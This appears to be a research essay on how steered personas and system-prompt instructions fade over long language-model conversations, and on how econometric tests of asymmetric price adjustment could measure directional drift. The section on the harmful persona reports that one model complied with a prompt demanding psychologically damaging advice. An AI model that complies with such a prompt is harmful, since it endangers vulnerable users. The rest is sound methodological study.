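If instructions only lose influence over time, λ, the fraction of a push that remains after each turn, should be the same in both directions. With λ = 0.8, pushes of +1 toward independence and −1 toward security shrink to +0.33 and −0.33 after five turns. A pull toward independence would make λ higher for pushes in that direction. With λ = 0.9 for independence and 0.6 for security, the same pushes shrink to +0.59 and −0.08.

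In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that a system prompt loses influence over a conversation. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they swapped in a test question and used code to score whether the reply followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy gradually followed its own prompt less as the rounds went on, and it began to follow the other copy's prompt.

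Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when a model writes the next one. In one part of a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This drop is only correlated with the return to the default, but artificially raising the share made the larger model follow its prompt more consistently, which suggests that attention plays a part.

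How quickly a model returns to its default depends partly on what the user asks for, not only on the number of turns. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven newer models the roles of fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually stopped playing the characters, and their scores on a personality test moved toward those of the same models with no role. Every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the instruction was always part of the input. The models dropped their roles faster when the user asked for practical help, such as recipes, than when the user interviewed the character, possibly because interview questions keep referring to the role.

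A model can also retain an instruction without acting on it. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked five models to play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. In questionnaires given partway through the conversations, the models kept reporting the symptom levels they had been assigned, but other models that rated the conversations gave lower symptom ratings over time. Scripted questions that kept returning to relevant school situations reduced this drift by up to 97%.

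### What reminders can and cannot show

If loss of influence were the only cause, repeating the instruction should restore its effect. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages, again with simulated students. Without reminders, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale that runs to 54. None of the methods tested stopped the drift, but some slowed the later decline. Repeating the full character description slowed it by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method, which used another model to find which behaviours had faded and write an instruction about them, slowed it by 87%.

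Repeating the description had a limited effect, which seems to suggest a second force, but the researchers removed each reminder after one reply. When they repeated the description on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches that included a repetition and fell by 5.2 over stretches without one. This fits an instruction that loses influence as it becomes less recent, although the stretches without a repetition also include the steep decline at the start. The more successful instructions did more than restore the description's influence, because they added new information about what to correct.

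These studies can't compare how quickly characters return to the default from opposite sides. Leins and colleagues left out students with few symptoms because earlier work had found that they hardly drift. In *Stable Personas* (2026), strong and moderate symptoms also faded while mild ones stayed stable. A student with mild symptoms probably behaves much like the default assistant from the start, so it has little room to drift. Testing both sides requires one character with more of a trait than the default and another with less.

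### When the user and the instruction disagree

In October 2026, Liscio and colleagues published an experiment that did push in both directions. They wrote ten scenarios, five that set self-direction against security and five that set universalism against power. The assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B. Another language model played the user for ten turns and argued for one of the scenario's two values, while the researchers steered the assistant toward that value or the opposing one.

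They compared four steering methods:

- a system prompt that named the value
- a system prompt with corrections, which a separate model triggered when it judged that the assistant was drifting
- activation steering at a constant strength
- activation steering that eased off when the activations already pointed toward the value

A linear probe measured the assistant's leaning at each turn. The probe is a simple formula, trained to estimate from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each value. A turn's score was the estimate for the favoured value minus the estimate for its opposite.

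When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, the value that the model favoured at baseline prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. This was usually true whether the user or the steering was pushing toward that value. Liscio and colleagues conclude that a model's own bias determines which of the two has the stronger effect.

This result shows the balance of values in the conversation, not whether one push had more effect than the other. A case counted as a win for the favoured value if the average score was above zero. Suppose a model scores 0.5 without steering, and the user and the instruction each move it by 0.8 in opposite directions. The pushes cancel, so the score stays at 0.5 and the favoured value wins, even though the model was equally steerable both ways.

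The 48 cases are also far from independent. They come from six combinations of model and trade-off, each of which appears eight times with the same scenarios and baseline. If each combination counts as only one piece of evidence, even six wins out of six would happen by chance one time in 64.

The probe adds further uncertainty. Given one text that expresses a value and one that does not, it ranked them correctly about 83% of the time. On texts with graded labels, its scores correlated with the labels at about 0.76 for security but only 0.24 to 0.30 for power. The researchers trained it on separate pieces of text and did not check its scores for these conversations against human judgments.

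### How the scores changed over ten turns

The first reply can be misleading about the rest of a conversation. In one set of conversations, the system prompt favoured self-direction and the user argued for security. Qwen scored 2.10 on the first turn, but between 0.1 and 0.4 on every later turn. Llama-70B declined steadily from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama-8B stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

Much of the fall in Qwen's score would have happened without the instruction, so a failed instruction doesn't explain all of it. The opening message was the same in every condition, so the user began to argue for security only on the second turn. Between the first and last turns, Qwen's score fell by 1.96 in these conversations. It fell by 1.18 when the user argued for security and the assistant had no instruction, and by 0.87 when neither the user nor the assistant had an instruction.

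A better test of unequal fading uses the conversations in which the user and the system prompt pushed in the same direction. Subtracting the unsteered conversation's drift from the published figures gives how much effect each push lost between the first and last turns. Negative numbers mean the push grew stronger.

| Trade-off and model | Lost when pushing toward the favoured value | Lost when pushing against it |
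|---|---|---|
| Self-direction or security, Qwen-14B | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction or security, Llama-8B | −0.26 | 0.92 |
| Self-direction or security, Llama-70B | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Universalism or power, Qwen-14B | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Universalism or power, Llama-8B | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Universalism or power, Llama-70B | −0.15 | 0.95 |

On average, pushes against the favoured value lost 0.52 and pushes toward it lost 0.15. A pull toward favoured values would produce this difference, but two of the six rows show the opposite pattern. A push that moved the model further at the start also had more effect to lose. λ describes the share of its effect that each push lost, which can't be calculated without the starting distances.

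Activation steering helps to separate the two causes because it acts on every token the assistant writes, while an early instruction gets further away as the conversation continues. By the same calculation, the effect of constant activation steering against the favoured value grew in five of the six combinations. In two of those, both with Llama models steered toward power, the text stayed fairly coherent, so incoherent writing probably doesn't explain the result.

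A strong pull toward favoured values should have weakened the effect of these pushes too. The results fit better with an early instruction losing influence as the conversation goes on, perhaps faster when it opposes the model's leaning. A weak pull could still exist, since a constant vector might outweigh it.

### When steering breaks the text

Activation steering lasted longer than prompting, but in some directions it made the models repeat themselves until they ran out of space. A separate language model rated the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. Without steering, the averages were between 83 and 93. With constant activation steering, and a user who pushed the same way, they were:

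| Steered toward | Qwen-14B | Llama-8B | Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction (favoured) | 87.7 | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Security | 25.0 | 28.5 | 79.3 |
| Universalism (favoured) | 86.0 | 24.5 | 68.1 |
| Power | 61.1 | 84.8 | 91.7 |

On the first trade-off, all three models broke down when steered against their baseline. Qwen did the same on the second, but both Llama models broke down when steered toward universalism, which they already favoured. The baseline therefore does not reliably predict which steering direction will damage the text.

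A useful steering strength can be only slightly below one that makes the text incoherent. When Liscio and colleagues steered Llama-8B toward security, coherence fell from 90.3 at strength 3 to 28.5 at strength 4 and 11.6 at strength 5. The method that reduced the steering strength usually delayed the breakdown but didn't prevent it. The two system-prompt methods kept the text fluent, so a user would have no obvious sign that the assistant had stopped following its instruction.

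### Sarcasm and coldness over 100 turns

Ten turns may be too few to show where the effect of steering settles as it fades. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (June 2026), Reani, Zhang and Tian followed conversations for 100 turns. They wrote 100 scripts of user messages, divided equally among entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every script once with no persona, once as a sarcastic adviser and once as a cold, machine-like adviser, for a total of 90,000 replies.

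The scripts were fixed, so the user's messages were identical in all three versions. This rules out one explanation that could apply in ordinary conversations, that the user reacts to the assistant's manner and prompts it to return to its default behavior.

A language model scored each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. For the sarcastic persona, the researchers averaged its distance from the default on harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness. For the cold persona, they used empathic language and human-likeness. They compared each reply with the default reply to the same message, so the measure allows for changes in the default. The average distances in the early and late parts of the conversations were:

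| Model | Sarcastic persona | Cold persona |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 (down 58%) | 2.71 → 1.96 (down 28%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 (down 61%) | 2.61 → 2.12 (down 19%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 (down 4%) | 2.97 → 2.51 (down 15%) |

DeepSeek and GPT lost most of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold persona faded in all three models, but it faded less than sarcasm in DeepSeek and GPT and more than sarcasm in Gemini. A general tendency to forget early instructions can't explain why the order differed between models.

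The speed of return also depended on the subject of the conversation. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic persona's distance from the default fell by about 2.5 points in finance but 1.0 in entertainment. The cold persona's distance fell by 1.3 points in mental health and 0.6 in both finance and entertainment. The instruction and the number of turns were the same across subjects, so the content of the messages must have affected the speed. Training that favours sympathy toward distressed users could have this effect, as could messages that make a warm reply seem more natural.

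The distance between a persona and the default can shrink because either one moves toward the other. For the cold persona, the published trends suggest that both moved. In DeepSeek, the persona's scores for empathy and human-likeness each rose by 0.82 points, while the average distance fell by 1.15. The remaining 0.33 apparently came from the default becoming less warm. By the same calculation, the default's movement accounts for about 30% to 40% of the cold persona's convergence across the three models. For the sarcastic persona, nearly all the convergence came from the persona.

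Other research confirms that a default can move. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models parts of a real programming session and then asked questions such as which programming language they liked best. They compared the answers with the same models' answers after meaningless text of the same length. After the real session, 17 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of typical assistant behaviour, often because they claimed personal preferences. The change appeared early rather than gradually, and one short reminder largely reversed it. The average size of the change across many sessions depended on which model did the scoring. Studies of reversion therefore need to compare the steered conversation with an unsteered one at every turn, because a default measured only at the start may soon be out of date.

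Two features of Reani and colleagues' design make the exact speeds less certain. They used a sliding window of unreported length for long conversations, so some of the model's earlier replies in character may have dropped out of its context. They also showed the scoring model human-rated examples from the same persona, subject and part of the conversation. If the late examples were milder, they could have lowered the scores of other late replies. Gemini's almost constant sarcasm suggests this effect was not large.

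### The harmful persona

Reani and colleagues separately tested a harmful persona, using a prompt that told the model to give unethical and psychologically damaging advice. They paired the prompt with one high-risk message about mental health and ran the pair 100 times on each model. In every run, DeepSeek's service returned a block or an error, GPT refused or gave a safe answer, and Gemini complied.

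Each model gave the same result every time, but the 300 runs repeat a single message, so they don't show how the models treat harmful personas in general or whether Gemini would keep up the role over a long conversation. DeepSeek's block may have come from a separate filter rather than the model. Still, the test shows that a model can drop a sarcastic persona gradually and refuse a harmful one immediately. Reani and colleagues treat these as different kinds of control by the provider.

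The main experiment shows that models return to the default, but it cannot show whether they return faster from cold or hostile personas than from warm ones, because neither persona it tested was warmer than the default. The sarcastic adviser was more hostile and the cold one more distant, so in both cases returning to the default meant giving a friendlier reply. If an effusively warm persona faded just as fast, loss of influence would be enough to explain the results. If it lasted longer, that would be evidence of a pull toward warmth.

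### Does the drift settle down?

A fading push might continue all the way to the baseline or level off before it gets there. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversation reaches an equilibrium, a level around which it fluctuates without growing further. They measured the divergence, D, between a model's probabilities for the next token and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a model that stays faithful to the user's goal. They then fitted a straight line to the changes from turn to turn:

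change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to move toward an equilibrium at D = −a/b, where its expected change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was about 20.4. With reminders of the goal, it fell to 17.6. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative values of b as a restoring force and conclude that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium. For Llama-3.1-70B, however, the fitted equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although they reduced that model's average divergence by 12% in simulated customer-service conversations.

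A negative b is weak evidence of a restoring force, because random variation alone also makes b negative. In repeated rolls of a die, a six is usually followed by a lower number and a one by a higher number. If each change is plotted against the roll before it, the fitted line has a slope of about −1, even though nothing pulls the die toward its average. For Llama-70B, b was −1.05, so its divergence on one turn hardly helped to predict its divergence on the next.

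The theory also requires 1 + b to lie between 0 and 1, so that a disturbance shrinks steadily. Only one of the six fitted values meets this condition. Divergence stayed within limits over these short conversations, but the data don't establish that a force brought it back.

The other experiments give mixed support for levelling off. Qwen's quick drop to a stable range in the conversations about self-direction and security fits an equilibrium, but the simulated students' symptoms were still fading after 28 messages. As Leins and colleagues point out, this continued fading doesn't directly contradict an equilibrium in Dongre and colleagues' study, because the two studies measure different things. Dongre and colleagues measure distance from a model that follows the user's goal, and their restoring force would bring the tested model back toward that goal, whereas reversion to default moves a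 model away from its instruction.

An equilibrium for steering needs a signed distance from the model's own default. One simple version adds a constant term, s, for the influence the instruction still has on each turn:

x(next turn) = λ · x(this turn) + s

With λ = 0.8 and s = 0.1, a push that starts at 1.5 falls to 1.3, then 1.14, and eventually settles at 0.5, a third of its original effect. If the instruction loses all influence, s is zero and the model returns to its baseline. A reminder on every turn would raise s, which would be consistent with the benefit of repeated prompts.

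In this version, directional asymmetry could mean that the model returns at different speeds from the two sides, or that it settles at unequal distances from the default. The divergence that Dongre and colleagues used can't detect either difference, because it gives the same value to equal movements in opposite directions. A formal test for unequal speeds needs the signed distance at every turn, measured in conversations with matched pushes in both directions and in an unsteered conversation for comparison.

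## Econometric tests for asymmetric adjustment

Drivers often complain that petrol prices rise quickly when oil gets more expensive but fall slowly when it gets cheaper. To check this, economists developed tests of whether a price rises to a new level faster than it falls to one. The same tests could show whether a model returns to its default faster after being steered in one direction than in the other. This use is a proposal, as no published study appears to have tried it.

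### Rockets and feathers

Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission compared graphs of weekly petrol prices and costs from 1987 to 1989, and found no difference in the average delay after rises and falls in cost. Bacon (1990), in *Rockets & Feathers*, replaced the graphs with a statistical test on fortnightly London prices from 1982 to 1990. In this model, the price moves each fortnight toward a target that reflects current costs:

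change in price = α · gap² + β · gap

The gap is the target minus the current price. Its square is positive whether the price is too low or too high, so a positive α speeds up rises and slows down falls. Bacon estimated α at 0.0265 and β at 0.281. With these estimates, a price that is 1 penny per litre too low closes about 31% of the gap in the first fortnight, while one that is 1 penny too high closes about 25%.

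The average delay was 4.38 fortnights when costs rose by 1 penny and 4.77 when they fell by the same amount, a difference of less than a week. For changes of 2 pence, the delays were 4.21 and 5.01 fortnights, so the delay depends on the size of the cost change as well as its direction. The asymmetry was statistically significant, but Bacon considered it too small to show that the market was uncompetitive.

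A test can show that two adjustment speeds differ without explaining why. In their survey *Asymmetric Price Transmission*, Meyer and von Cramon-Taubadel (2004) note that policymakers often treat such differences as evidence of market failure, although economists have proposed many conflicting theories about their causes.

### Adding up rises and falls

An older method comes from research on farm output. Burt (1989), in *Irreversible Supply Functions*, describes the version that Wolffram proposed and Houck modified. It splits every change in an input x, such as a crop's price, into a rise or a fall and keeps a running total of each. If the price goes from 10 to 12, back to 11 and then up to 13, the total of rises, x⁺, goes 0, 2, 2, 4. The total of falls, x⁻, goes 0, 0, −1, −1. The outcome y, here farm output, then depends on both totals:

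y = a + β⁺x⁺ + β⁻x⁻ + error

If β⁺ and β⁻ differ, price rises and falls of the same size have unequal effects. Otherwise, this is an ordinary response to the price.

Burt mainly objects that such a difference has a permanent effect. Suppose β⁺ is 0.8 and β⁻ is 0.5. A price that rises by 1 and then falls by 1 leaves output 0.3 higher, and ten such cycles leave it 3 higher. Farm output should eventually depend on the price, not on how often it has fluctuated, though a permanent effect might be realistic for a habit-forming product. Burt also warns that a model can produce apparent asymmetry if it leaves out a trend. The running total of price rises can only go up, so it can stand in for anything that grows over time, such as better technology.

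The exact definition of the variables can also affect the conclusions. Frondel, Schmidt and Vance (2016), in *Asymmetry*, showed that Wolffram's method, Houck's method and a simpler one based on period-to-period changes are equivalent in theory, but could lead to different conclusions when applied to data on American coffee consumption.

Shin, Yu and Greenwood-Nimmo (2011), in *Modelling Asymmetric Cointegration and Dynamic Multipliers in a Nonlinear ARDL Framework*, combined the running totals with gradual adjustment. Their nonlinear autoregressive distributed lag (NARDL) model explains a variable by its own past and by the current and past values of the two totals. With the fewest possible lags, it is:

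Δy_t = a + ρy_{t−1} + θ⁺x⁺_{t−1} + θ⁻x⁻_{t−1} + π⁺Δx⁺_t + π⁻Δx⁻_t + error

The symbol Δ means the change since the previous period. The coefficients π⁺ and π⁻ are the immediate effects of a rise and a fall. The coefficient ρ is negative, and its size is the share of the remaining gap that closes each period. The long-run effects are β⁺ = −θ⁺/ρ and β⁻ = −θ⁻/ρ. A Wald test, which Blandfort and colleagues also used, can check whether the two immediate effects are equal and, separately, whether the two long-run effects are equal.

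Rises and falls in a variable can differ in their long-run effects, in how quickly those effects appear, or in both. Shin and colleagues estimated that in the United States between 1982 and 2003, output had to grow by 10.3% to lower unemployment by 1%, but had to shrink by only 3.5% to raise it by 1%. For Korean petrol, rises and falls in cost had equal long-run effects on prices, but prices rose faster than they fell.

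The running totals complicate the model's statistical theory, so Cho, Greenwood-Nimmo and Shin (2026) estimate the model in two steps in *Two-Step Nonlinear ARDL Estimation*. A more serious limitation for steering is that the model has only one adjustment rate, ρ. The paths after a rise and a fall can differ because their immediate and long-run effects differ, but a gap of a given size closes at the same rate from either side. Testing whether the rates differ requires a model with two of them.

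### Two speeds of return

In *Investigation of Production, Sales and Inventory Relationships Using Multicointegration*, Granger and Lee (1989) studied such a model with monthly data on 27 American industries and industry groups. A firm has a reason to cut production when unsold stock builds up, and to raise it when sales exceed production. They found evidence that the pull toward balance was stronger after one kind of imbalance than after the other.

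The usual way to write this is to split the gap, g, into a part above equilibrium and a part below it:

Δy_t = −k⁺g⁺_{t−1} − k⁻g⁻_{t−1} + effects of recent changes + error

Here g⁺ equals the gap when y is above equilibrium and is zero otherwise, and g⁻ is defined the same way for gaps below equilibrium. Each period, a share k⁺ of a gap above equilibrium closes, as does a share k⁻ of a gap below it. The null hypothesis is that k⁺ and k⁻ are equal. In *Estimating Asymmetric Price Transmission with the Error Correction Representation*, von Cramon-Taubadel (1998) recommended this approach for German pork prices after finding that earlier tests were inconsistent with a stable long-run relationship between the prices.

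Threshold models allow the speed to change at any point, not only at equilibrium. Enders and Granger (1998), in *Unit-Root Tests and Asymmetric Adjustment*, developed tests for these models and applied them to interest rates. Enders and Siklos (2001), in *Cointegration and Threshold Adjustment*, extended them to the gap between two related series. Ferreira, Menezes and Mendes, in *Asymmetric Conditional Volatility in International Stock Markets*, set out the formula, which in the notation used above is:

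Δg_t = −I_t k₁g_{t−1} − (1 − I_t)k₂g_{t−1} + error

I_t switches the model between two adjustment speeds. In the threshold autoregressive (TAR) model, it equals 1 when the last gap was at or above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. If τ is zero, the model has one speed above equilibrium and another below it. In the momentum version (M-TAR), I_t depends on whether the gap last rose or fell. A price could then return to equilibrium quickly after a fall and slowly after a rise, whether it is above or below equilibrium.

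A threshold model can describe adjustment that starts only when the gap from equilibrium is large. Jawadi, Million and Arouri (2009), in *Stock market integration in the Latin American markets*, tested for this kind of adjustment between the United States and five Latin American stock markets. They found strong evidence only for Mexico, whose index corrected gaps at an estimated rate of 0.35 a month in one regime and 0.01 in the other. In theory, investors have little reason to trade on a gap smaller than the cost of trading. A language model might similarly return toward its default after a large departure but not after a slight one.

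Manera and Grasso (2005), in *Asymmetric Error Correction Models for the Oil-Gasoline Price Relationship*, fitted three such models to the same monthly petrol data from five countries, because earlier work had not systematically checked how much the results depended on the choice of model. Anyone who applies these tests to steering must also choose a model, and should do so before seeing the data.

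### From petrol to steering

The parts of the petrol problem correspond to parts of a steering experiment:

| Petrol | Steering |
|---|---|
| Retail price | Value score, in log-odds |
| Oil price | Steering strength |
| Price that costs would justify | Baseline, once the push has ended |
| Fortnight | Turn of the conversation |

A researcher could measure the score after each turn by copying the conversation, asking the copy a fixed set of test questions and then discarding it, so that the test doesn't affect the next turn. Activation steering suits the experiment best because its strength can change at any turn. If positive numbers push the careers assistant toward independence and negative ones push it toward security, a schedule might run 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0. A prompt's effect is harder to weaken because the old instruction stays in the conversation even after the researcher gives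 a new one.

The NARDL model treats a change in strength from −2 to −1 as a rise, although the researcher has only weakened a push toward security. It compares upward and downward changes, whereas the error-correction model compares the two sides of the baseline, so a result from one can't substitute for a result from the other.

Three kinds of asymmetry could appear in such an experiment. First, matched pushes may move the first reply by different amounts, which is what Blandfort and colleagues measured. Second, gaps of equal size may close at different rates. Third, the score at a given steering strength may depend on how the conversation got there, which is called path dependence. For example, the strength might return to zero while the score stays 0.3 above that of an unsteered conversation.

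A half-life is the time it takes for half of a gap to close, so it measures the speed of adjustment but not its size. In the American unemployment data, the effect of an upturn had a shorter half-life than that of a downturn, but the downturn changed the number of jobs more. A push toward security could fade more slowly than one toward independence and still have less effect throughout the conversation because it started smaller.

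A language model may show path dependence because its earlier replies remain in the conversation. To test this, a researcher can switch off the steering, replace the steered replies with unsteered ones, and let the conversation continue. Before continuing, the researcher has to recompute the model's stored calculations for earlier tokens from the edited text, because they can also carry traces of the steering. If the path dependence disappears, the steered replies caused it.

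Burt's warning about trends applies to a schedule that keeps returning to zero. The total rises and total falls then grow at almost the same pace in opposite directions, so any difference between β⁺ and β⁻ looks like a steady drift. Conversations can also drift without steering, as Reani and colleagues' default replies did. Each steered conversation should therefore be compared with an unsteered one at every turn, and the schedule should start at different turns in different conversations.

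*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) is the closest work on language models. Subaharan gave a 7-billion-parameter model an external emotional state. A formula updated the state after each turn, and a prompt fed it back to the model. The 25-turn conversation turned hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan measured path dependence as the area between the falling and recovering parts of the emotional score, which was 4.36 with no momentum in the state and 21.19 with high momentum. Because the formula imposed this momentum, the experiment doesn't show how a model's own values return to their default. It also didn't test whether the score fell and recovered at different speeds.

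### A worked example

Suppose the unsteered careers assistant recommends the freer job 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41. A researcher steers some conversations toward independence and others toward security, adjusting the strength until both groups are 1.5 log-odds units from that baseline, then switches the steering off. The remaining gap shrinks by 10% each turn in the conversations steered toward independence and by 40% in those steered toward security.

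| Turns since the push ended | Gap, independence side | Freer job | Gap, security side | Freer job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 87% | −1.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.35 | 85% | −0.90 | 38% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 83% | −0.54 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 78% | −0.12 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | −0.01 | 60% |

If a share k of the gap closes each turn, the half-life is:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − k)

This gives about 6.6 turns on the independence side and 1.4 on the security side. Testing only the first reply would have shown the two pushes to be equally successful.

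The regression for the turns after the push is:

Δg_t = −k⁺g⁺_{t−1} − k⁻g⁻_{t−1} + error

The null hypothesis is k⁺ = k⁻. Suppose the researcher estimates k⁺ at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, and k⁻ at 0.40 with a standard error of 0.08. If the two estimates are independent, the Wald statistic is:

(0.40 − 0.10)² / (0.08² + 0.05²) = 10.1

If the speeds were equal, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the researcher rejects equality. With the same estimates but standard errors twice as large, the statistic would be 2.5, which is too small to reject equality.

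In one version of Burt's model of American crop output from 1914 to 1951, the adjustment to a price change had a half-life of about 2.7 years after a rise and 8.4 years after a fall. But the 38 annual observations were too few to rule out equal speeds, and much of the information about asymmetry apparently came from two of them, 1934 and 1936.

The regression assumes that the score returns to the baseline, but an instruction that remains in the conversation may keep it above or below that level. The equation then needs separate long-run levels for scores above and below the baseline. Otherwise, an effect that quickly falls to a third of its original size and stays there will look like one that fades slowly.

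### What does not carry over

Unlike a petrol price, a probability has an upper limit, so a model that returns to its baseline at equal speeds from above and below can appear to return much faster from one side. Suppose the baseline is 80% and a gap of 1.5 in log-odds closes by 30% a turn from either side. After one turn, the model has moved from 94.7% to 92.0% from above, or from 47.2% to 58.3% from below. In percentage points, it has closed 19% of the gap from above and 34% from below. Calculating the score in log-odds for each question avoids this error. The problem is harder to correct when a judge rates replies from 1 to 7, because a strongly steered reply may already have the highest possible rating.

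Noise in the scores can also create a false difference in speed, because random variation alone makes gaps seem to close, as it can in Dongre and colleagues' regression. If R is the share of the variation in the measured gaps that is real, a regression through the baseline gives:

apparent k = kR + (1 − R)

Suppose the true rate is 20% on both sides. If one push is strong enough to make R 0.9, the apparent rate is 28%. If the other push is weaker and R is 0.5, the apparent rate is 60%, so a difference in the size of the response looks like a difference in speed.

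Chan, Giannerini and colleagues (2021) showed in *Testing for threshold regulation in presence of measurement error* that noisy data can make ordinary threshold tests unreliable. They added a term for the previous period's error and resampled the data with a bootstrap that allows the amount of noise to vary. With language models, a researcher can reduce the noise directly, most simply by averaging the gaps across many conversations at each turn before calculating how fast they close. Another way is to score each turn with two separate sets of questions and use one score as an instrument for the other, a standard correction that relies only on the variation the two scores share. Neither method corrects for a judge that systematically underrates one value, so researchers still need human ratings for a sample of replies from both sides.

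Replies in a conversation are not independent, since each one responds to those before it. If every pair of replies in a ten-turn conversation had a correlation of 0.5, then 1,000 replies from 100 conversations would estimate an average about as precisely as 180 independent replies. Standard errors therefore have to be calculated with the conversation as the unit of data, which statisticians call clustering. If many conversations share a scenario, clustering by scenario is safer. The ten scenarios in Liscio and colleagues' experiment would be very few clusters, however many times each one was run.

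Econometric methods also tend to need longer series than conversations provide. In simulations by Shin and colleagues, a test for unequal short-run effects had only moderate power with 100 observations, and the estimated speed of return was slightly too high. Few steering experiments last 100 turns. But an economist has only one history of the oil price, while a researcher can run the same conversation hundreds of times. The researcher should keep these runs as separate short series, because joining them would make each fresh start look like a sudden return to the baseline. The researcher can also estimate the baseline from unsteered conversations instead of inferring it from a few turns of a steered one.

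If most of a gap closes within one turn, measuring once a turn will miss how it closes. Bacon used fortnightly prices because monthly data can badly distort the estimated speed of adjustment when some of the adjustment happens within a month. If a model's score returns this quickly, the researcher could measure it several times within each reply.

Much of the econometric methodology deals with series that have a unit root, meaning that they can wander without a fixed level to return to, as fuel prices can. Two such series are cointegrated if some combination of them stays stable, as petrol and oil prices might. Unit roots are usually not a problem in steering experiments, because the researcher sets the steering strength and nothing suggests that a value score wanders without limit over 20 turns. There is then no reason to test for cointegration. Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual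 critical values apply when the series have no unit root.

The usual tests become less reliable when a push in one direction doesn't fade at all, so that k is zero on that side. Enders and Siklos's method includes a joint test of whether both speeds are zero, in which case the series doesn't return to equilibrium. In a steering experiment, running some conversations for much longer would help show directly whether the gap persists.

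If the two adjustment speeds in a threshold model are equal, as the null hypothesis assumes, there is no threshold to estimate. The usual solution is to calculate the test statistic for many possible thresholds and take the largest. That statistic will often be high by chance, so comparing it with an ordinary critical value would produce too many false positives. Software from Estima automates a related search for the best-fitting threshold, excluding a chosen fraction of the highest and lowest values.

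In *The validity of bootstrap testing in the threshold framework*, Giannerini, Goracci and Rahbek (2022) create artificial series in which the null hypothesis is true by fitting a model with a single adjustment speed and resampling its errors. They then find the largest test statistic in each series. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data. In their simulations, this test had the correct rate of false positives with only 50 observations, even when the standard test rejected the null hypothesis far too often.

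Their proof covers a single series, so a version for conversations would need its own simulations. It should resample whole conversations or scenarios to preserve the dependence between turns. A simpler option is to fix the threshold at the baseline in the main test instead of estimating it. This is possible because the researcher knows which way each conversation was pushed and can measure the baseline separately. An exploratory analysis can then search for other thresholds.

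### A design to separate the causes

The experiment needs two rounds. The first applies the same steering vector at equal strength in both directions and measures the size of the response. The second adjusts the strengths until the starting gaps are equal in log-odds, then switches the steering off and measures the speed of return. Without equal starting gaps, a model that returns faster from larger gaps could seem to return at different speeds from the two sides, as Bacon's equation illustrates.

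Both rounds should use questions on which the model starts near 20%, 50% and 80%, with a random vector as a control. The scripted users should send identical messages in every version of a conversation, as they did in Reani and colleagues' study.

A simple test of the second round needs no regression. If u is the average score after a push toward independence, d the average after a push toward security and b the unsteered average, all at the same turn, then the difference between the remaining gaps is:

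(u − b) − (b − d) = u + d − 2b

Since the gaps started equal, a nonzero value at a later turn means one has closed faster than the other. The baseline counts twice in this formula, so the most efficient design has twice as many unsteered conversations as conversations steered in each direction.

Suppose scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. In the worked example, the remaining gaps after five turns are 0.89 and 0.12. Detecting that difference 90% of the time takes about 640 conversations: 160 in each direction and 320 unsteered. If the gaps instead close by 20% and 30% a turn, the total is about 6,600. Osińska and Gałecki (2022) also found in simulations that the performance of an extended Enders–Siklos test depended strongly on the difference between the two adjustment speeds. Comparing conversations that use the same script should reduce the number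 needed, because differences between scripts cancel out.

Running the tests on the published Olmo 3 models would show whether the asymmetry first appears in the base model, after SFT, after DPO or after reinforcement learning. The base model would need a dialogue format and some worked examples. This comparison can locate the asymmetry but can't identify its cause, because each stage changes many things at once. For that, the researcher has to train copies of one base model that differ in a single respect:

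| Possible cause | What the researcher changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Data imbalance | The share of SFT responses that favour each value | The easier direction reverses when the majority value does |
| Refusals | Whether the SFT data includes safety examples | Asymmetry appears with the safety examples and shrinks on questions the model answers in both directions |
| Anchoring | The strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model | Copies with different SFT data keep more of their differences when the penalty is stronger |

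Three copies of the model would be enough to start testing whether data imbalance causes the asymmetry. In the first copy's tuning data, 80% of the relevant responses favour independence. In the second's, 80% favour security, and in the third's, they are evenly split. If all three copies are easier to steer toward independence, the cause probably lies in pretraining or in how the network represents the two values.

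For refusals, a fourth copy adds safety examples to the evenly split data. The researcher should report bounds for the missing answers and choose test questions that appear equally risky.

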